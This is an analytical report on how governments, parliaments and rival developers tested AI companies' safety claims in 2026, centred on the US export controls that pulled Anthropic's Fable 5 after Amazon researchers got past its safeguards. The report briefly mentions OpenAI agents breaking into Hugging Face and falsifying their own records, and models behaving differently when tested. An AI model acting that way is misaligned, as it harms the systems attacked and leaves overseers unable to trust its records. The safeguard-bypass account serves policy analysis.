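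Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies record every job run on their chips and publish the share of computing power used to make models more capable. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that the basic method isn't robust enough against cheating, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points, auditors could confirm a drop from 66% to 20%, but not which of two companies reporting 20% and 24% was actually devoting less to capabilities. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power, so even a rough figure would give outsiders new information.

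Researchers are also working on proofs about training. Peigné (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argues that such proofs can work but lists thirteen open research and engineering problems.

States face a harder problem than companies because a government might tamper with the chips in its own data centres. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that signed statements from those chips would probably not be enough. Inspectors could add sensors that measure power use from outside. Because the readings are coarse, they reveal few trade secrets and are easier for a government to accept, but they cannot identify a particular model. Under another proposal, inspectors would make a chip fill its memory with random data and quickly answer queries about it, leaving no room for a hidden program.

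### Questions that a proof leaves open

Cryptographic and hardware proofs can establish which model ran, what it scored and perhaps how much computing power a company used. But even a genuine score is a poor guide to safety if the test was badly chosen, and the same model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A proof about one model also doesn't rule out another that the company hasn't disclosed. Most of the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, and outsiders would have learned nothing about it from proofs about the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To rule out hidden models, inspectors would have to account for all of a company's chips, including any it rents. This is one reason the highest assurance levels can't yet be achieved.

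Cryptographic commitments could make a company's records more reliable. If OpenAI had published a hash of its monitoring logs every day, METR could have confirmed that nobody altered them after the attack. But the hashes wouldn't have shown that the logs were accurate when they were written, and some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records as they worked.

A proof also cannot make managers act on a warning. A signed and dated copy of OpenAI's June alert would have proved that the staff on call received it, but they could still have let the test continue.

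## How regulators and rivals have responded to such claims

Governments and rival developers are better placed than most outsiders to test one developer's claim to be safer than the others, because governments can demand information that customers never see and rivals have the expertise to judge it. The most complete record of a government reacting to such a claim covers 18 days in June 2026, when US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

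### How Fable 5 came off the market

Officials already had reasons to distrust Anthropic when it released Fable 5. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to win rules in its own favour. The fight over the Pentagon's terms came next. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a later quarrel over Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use it, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

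A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Accounts differ on what officials thought of Anthropic's timing. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the company said it had the government's explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said only that it had given notice several times and the government hadn't objected. According to Lawfare, an official said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined.

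| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 11 | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, then impose export controls; Anthropic takes the models offline that evening |
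| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases Sol to the public |

The order barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore had to judge it from leaks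 and Anthropic's description.

### What each side cited

The government's case began with Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also contacted officials. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and that the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official regarded the NSA's check as "proof", We Got This Covered reported. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

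Amazon was a credible witness because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company did badly. But it also develops its own models. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, so he was not simply complaining that Anthropic was worse than the rest.

Anthropic responded on June 12 that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The June 12 statement was incomplete because it didn't mention that code, but the later tests support Anthropic's argument that attackers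 gained little from the bypass.

Some security specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security advises on software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders of a system normally ask. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. His account supports Anthropic's argument that Fable 5 added little, but it also raises doubts about the safeguards on Anthropic's other models.

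Administration officials and Anthropic also disagreed about what the workaround exposed. Officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos. Anthropic said it exposed no ability unique to Mythos. A tester could settle this by using the workaround to give Fable 5 a set of tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test.

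The dispute was harder to judge because Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Suppose Company A blocks 100 harmful kinds of request and 900 harmless ones, while Company B blocks only the 100 harmful ones. A tester who gets A's model to answer one of the 900 has found a jailbreak, but B's model would have answered without any trick. Counting jailbreaks would make A look worse, although both companies block all 100 harmful kinds.

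The official who accused Anthropic of "recklessness" was describing how it responded to the warning, while Anthropic was defending the strength of its safeguards. Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic may have offered to fix the flaw once it understood it, while officials took its argument that the flaw was minor as a refusal. Lawfare blamed the company for dismissing the warning and had little objection to its precautions before the release.

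### What changed the decision

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day after the order, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. By June 16 the talks had stalled. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model.

The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Lutnick had assessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and approved a list of recipients. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, but he reserved the right to change his mind. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had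 dealt with the concerns about jailbreaks.

By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more of customers' harmless coding requests. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the government's tests.

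Anthropic reported that CAISI, the US government's testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, its tests alone can't explain why the government restricted Fable 5 on June 12 and allowed it on June 30. The filter, the promises and a change of tone all came between those dates. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a report that Fortune (2026) carried, that having co-founder Tom Brown take part in the talks with Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background reduced friction.

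Nobody can tell these causes apart using the public record. Most likely, officials wanted a fix for the particular bypass and a say in later releases, and got both. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He did not say that Anthropic's safeguards were better than anyone else's.

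### How the government treated OpenAI's Sol

OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol before launching it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". According to The Next Web (2026), the government approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name.

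| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| How it intervened | A legally binding order | A request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 partners |
| Delay before the public could use it | 19 days offline | 13 days after the preview began |

CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman said federal reviewers had raised concerns and OpenAI had resolved them, according to Quartz (2026). He said a developer that wants to release a powerful model widely needs "to be able to be confident in your safety claims".

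After news broke that OpenAI had government approval, a White House official denied that the government had given it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), citing the June executive order, which bars mandatory licensing. The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement a week earlier that his department had approved Fable 5. If officials deny making a decision, they don't have to explain the evidence behind it, and other developers can't learn what would satisfy them. In August, a group of senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

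The government applied roughly the same threshold to both companies. An official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. But the government's treatment of the two companies differed in severity, and the public record doesn't show how much of the difference was due to OpenAI's earlier cooperation, Fable 5 already being on sale, or Anthropic's poor relations with the White House.

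### Parliament's request for METR's report

British legislators have mostly asked whether the whole industry is safe enough. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called it "a clear conflict of interest" for Matt Clifford to take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Later that month, Parliament summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026).

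Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the full version of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. He gave the company a week to hand over the report or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, repeated the company's argument that the missing material was commercially sensitive. She also repeated its admission that the redactions make METR's work hard to check, and gave one general reason for all of them.

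Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have grounds for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still show the committee a copy in confidence. He gave the company until December 11. He also wrote that its reasoning reinforced concerns that developers "are prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

Byrne has the stronger argument so far. White's reason justifies withholding the material from competitors, but not from a committee that would read it under supervision. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since committee members are politicians and the material would interest every rival. It could address that worry by letting a few members read the report at its London office, much as security auditors read sensitive documents on a developer's premises.

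Anthropic also withheld a model from the British government's AI Security Institute in September, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Three months later, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". His answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), didn't mention the withheld model.

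### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. To answer this allegation, OpenAI has to defend its own conduct. It would gain little by showing that Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems.

American courts have long recognized that a company can be as careful as others and still not be careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, tugboat owners lost barges in a storm after failing to equip their boats with working radios. Most of the industry also lacked them, but the appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A judge could apply the same reasoning to AI developers, whatever legal grounds California relies on.

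A lawsuit can also produce better evidence than a voluntary inquiry. METR investigated the attack by agreement with OpenAI, which set the period under review. If the case goes ahead, California can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over records from May and June, when staff missed the early warnings. Much of that evidence may stay sealed from the public, but a judge would see it.

### What rivals have said and done

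Rivals seldom discuss Anthropic's safety in public. The clearest exception is Altman's remark about "fear-based marketing", made when Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. He attacked the company's motive but did not address whether its safeguards work. Altman stayed silent about the export controls in June, according to Herrera and Nolan. The accusation of regulatory capture came from Sacks, who is not a rival developer.

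Two of today's leading developers exist partly because their founders distrusted an earlier one. In 2015, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build very powerful AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first, according to an email made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements with the company, including over how seriously it took safety. The founders of both companies took a large risk rather than rely on others to be careful, so their distrust was probably sincere. But founders also gain money and influence from starting a company, and each new competitor made it harder for all the developers to slow down.

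A rival that wanted to check another developer's claim would also have to consider competition law. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. No court has accepted that theory, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about executives exchanging evidence on when each would pause. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

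### Self-interest and secrecy

People discount a claim when the speaker profits from being believed. Anthropic had a valuation of $965 billion in June and was preparing to sell shares, so it had a strong financial reason to call the jailbreak minor. Officials gave more weight to Amazon, which was speaking against its own investment. Fortune paraphrased Sacks as calling Amazon a "highly credible, trusted partner" of both sides. But officials also asked the NSA to check, so their decision didn't depend only on whose motives they trusted.

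Self-interest explains less of the British dispute. METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up was uncomfortable for the company, but Anthropic broadly agreed with it. Byrne objected to the missing evidence and didn't challenge the finding itself.

In June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, so it had to guess which report officials were relying on. The public couldn't read Amazon's report, the NSA's findings or the order itself. But this secrecy can't explain why the government remained unconvinced. Anthropic says US officials had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the release. Some parts of the government therefore had good access to the evidence, but the people who made the decision on June 12 may never have seen the results or may have trusted the NSA more. The June executive order had split responsibility for testing among several agencies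 instead of putting CAISI in charge.

### No agreed scale for jailbreaks

The lack of a common standard explains more of the June dispute than secrecy does. Officials had not agreed how serious a safeguard failure must be to justify withdrawing a product. The NSA believed that someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, while CAISI apparently thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. They can both be right, since strong safeguards can still fail against a skilled attacker.

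Anthropic has since published a draft scale for this purpose and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

How serious Amazon's technique appears would depend heavily on how the scores are combined. Suppose an assessor who accepts Anthropic's account gives it 1 out of 10 for capability and 2 for breadth, but 9 for ease and 9 for discoverability, because the technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The average is 5.25, which sounds fairly serious, but multiplying the scores gives less than 2% of the maximum. Multiplying makes more sense here, because an attacker gains nothing from an easy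 way to get something already available. However, an official who believed the bypass exposed Mythos's full abilities would give it 9 or 10 for capability, and no formula would settle that disagreement about the capability score.

### Rankings and the regulator's question

Regulators have to apply the same rule to every company, and they can't tell from a ranking whether a product is safe enough. Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index, which was published a week after the government lifted the controls, but that ranking would not have helped Lutnick on June 12.

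This explanation fits the British hearing, California's lawsuit and the threshold officials described for Mythos-level models. It fits the US government's actions less well. Lutnick's order named only one company, and the demand for unbreakable safeguards would have removed every leading model from the market if officials had applied it to every developer. Anthropic made that point on June 12. It also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, so it was not objecting to regulation itself.

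Officials applying an absolute standard can still use comparisons. Anthropic's tests on other companies' models were relevant because officials needed to know what harm the bypass added. If eight other models can write the same exploit code, withdrawing Fable 5 would not protect anyone from that code. But the tests do not show whether Anthropic is more careful than those companies.

### Promises that outlast the people who made them

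None of the officials quoted in these cases said they doubted Anthropic because its future managers might behave differently. That explanation fits the rivals' response better. OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015 as a non-profit free from the need to make money for investors, and four years later it created a for-profit arm to raise capital. Altman was involved at both stages, so a company can abandon a founding arrangement without a change of leader. Competitors can also cite a more recent example, Anthropic's own decision in February to drop its commitment to pause.

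Lutnick's terms also suggest that he didn't want to depend on anyone's good record. He obtained continuing commitments from Anthropic and kept the power to restore the restrictions. Both would still be useful to the government if Amodei left or changed his mind.

### Political conflict

The quarrel was partly political. Some in the administration had called Anthropic "woke". One official told Axios that colleagues had considered the company "a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give it a chance now felt betrayed. When Anthropic enlisted an outside security expert, the administration saw the expert as a "radical Democrat". An expert's politics don't affect whether Haiku 4.5 can write a piece of exploit code, so officials who dismissed the expert over politics were ignoring evidence they could have checked.

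Politics alone doesn't explain the intervention, though. The government also held back OpenAI's Sol, even though OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did and Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, and the department lifted the controls while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

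The treatment of Sol is imperfect evidence, because officials may have restricted it partly to avoid looking biased after June 12. Politics probably affected how officials intervened more than it affected the worry that led them to intervene. If they had trusted Anthropic, they would have had less reason to give it a 90-minute deadline and could have asked for a pause while both sides read Amazon's report.

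### Evidence that persuaded someone

The administration accepted Amazon's finding within a day. A successful attack is easy to check, because a second team can repeat it. Checking Anthropic's statement that its safeguards were the most effective yet would have taken weeks, because officials would have had to attack several companies' models with equal effort. Governments therefore tend to accept bad news about a developer sooner than good news, even when the good news is true.

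CAISI's tests are the closest example of reassuring evidence working. Both Fable 5 and Sol were released to the public after CAISI had examined them and the companies' engineers had answered officials' questions. The testers worked for the government, so officials didn't have to rely on someone the developer had chosen. The testers could also see confidential material without publishing it, and report a fault in time for the company to fix it. Parliament had none of these advantages with METR's report. But CAISI's tests were only part of each negotiation, and the public knows CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 only from Anthropic. The White House also denies that Sol needed approval at all.

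Rivals have been more willing to adopt each other's safety measures than to believe each other's safety claims. OpenAI limited access to its specialised hacking model after Anthropic had limited Mythos, even though Altman regarded Anthropic's restrictions as marketing. OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are helping to write the scale for jailbreaks. In each case, a company could see what its competitor had done and copy it without great sacrifice, and public or official pressure made it awkward to refuse.
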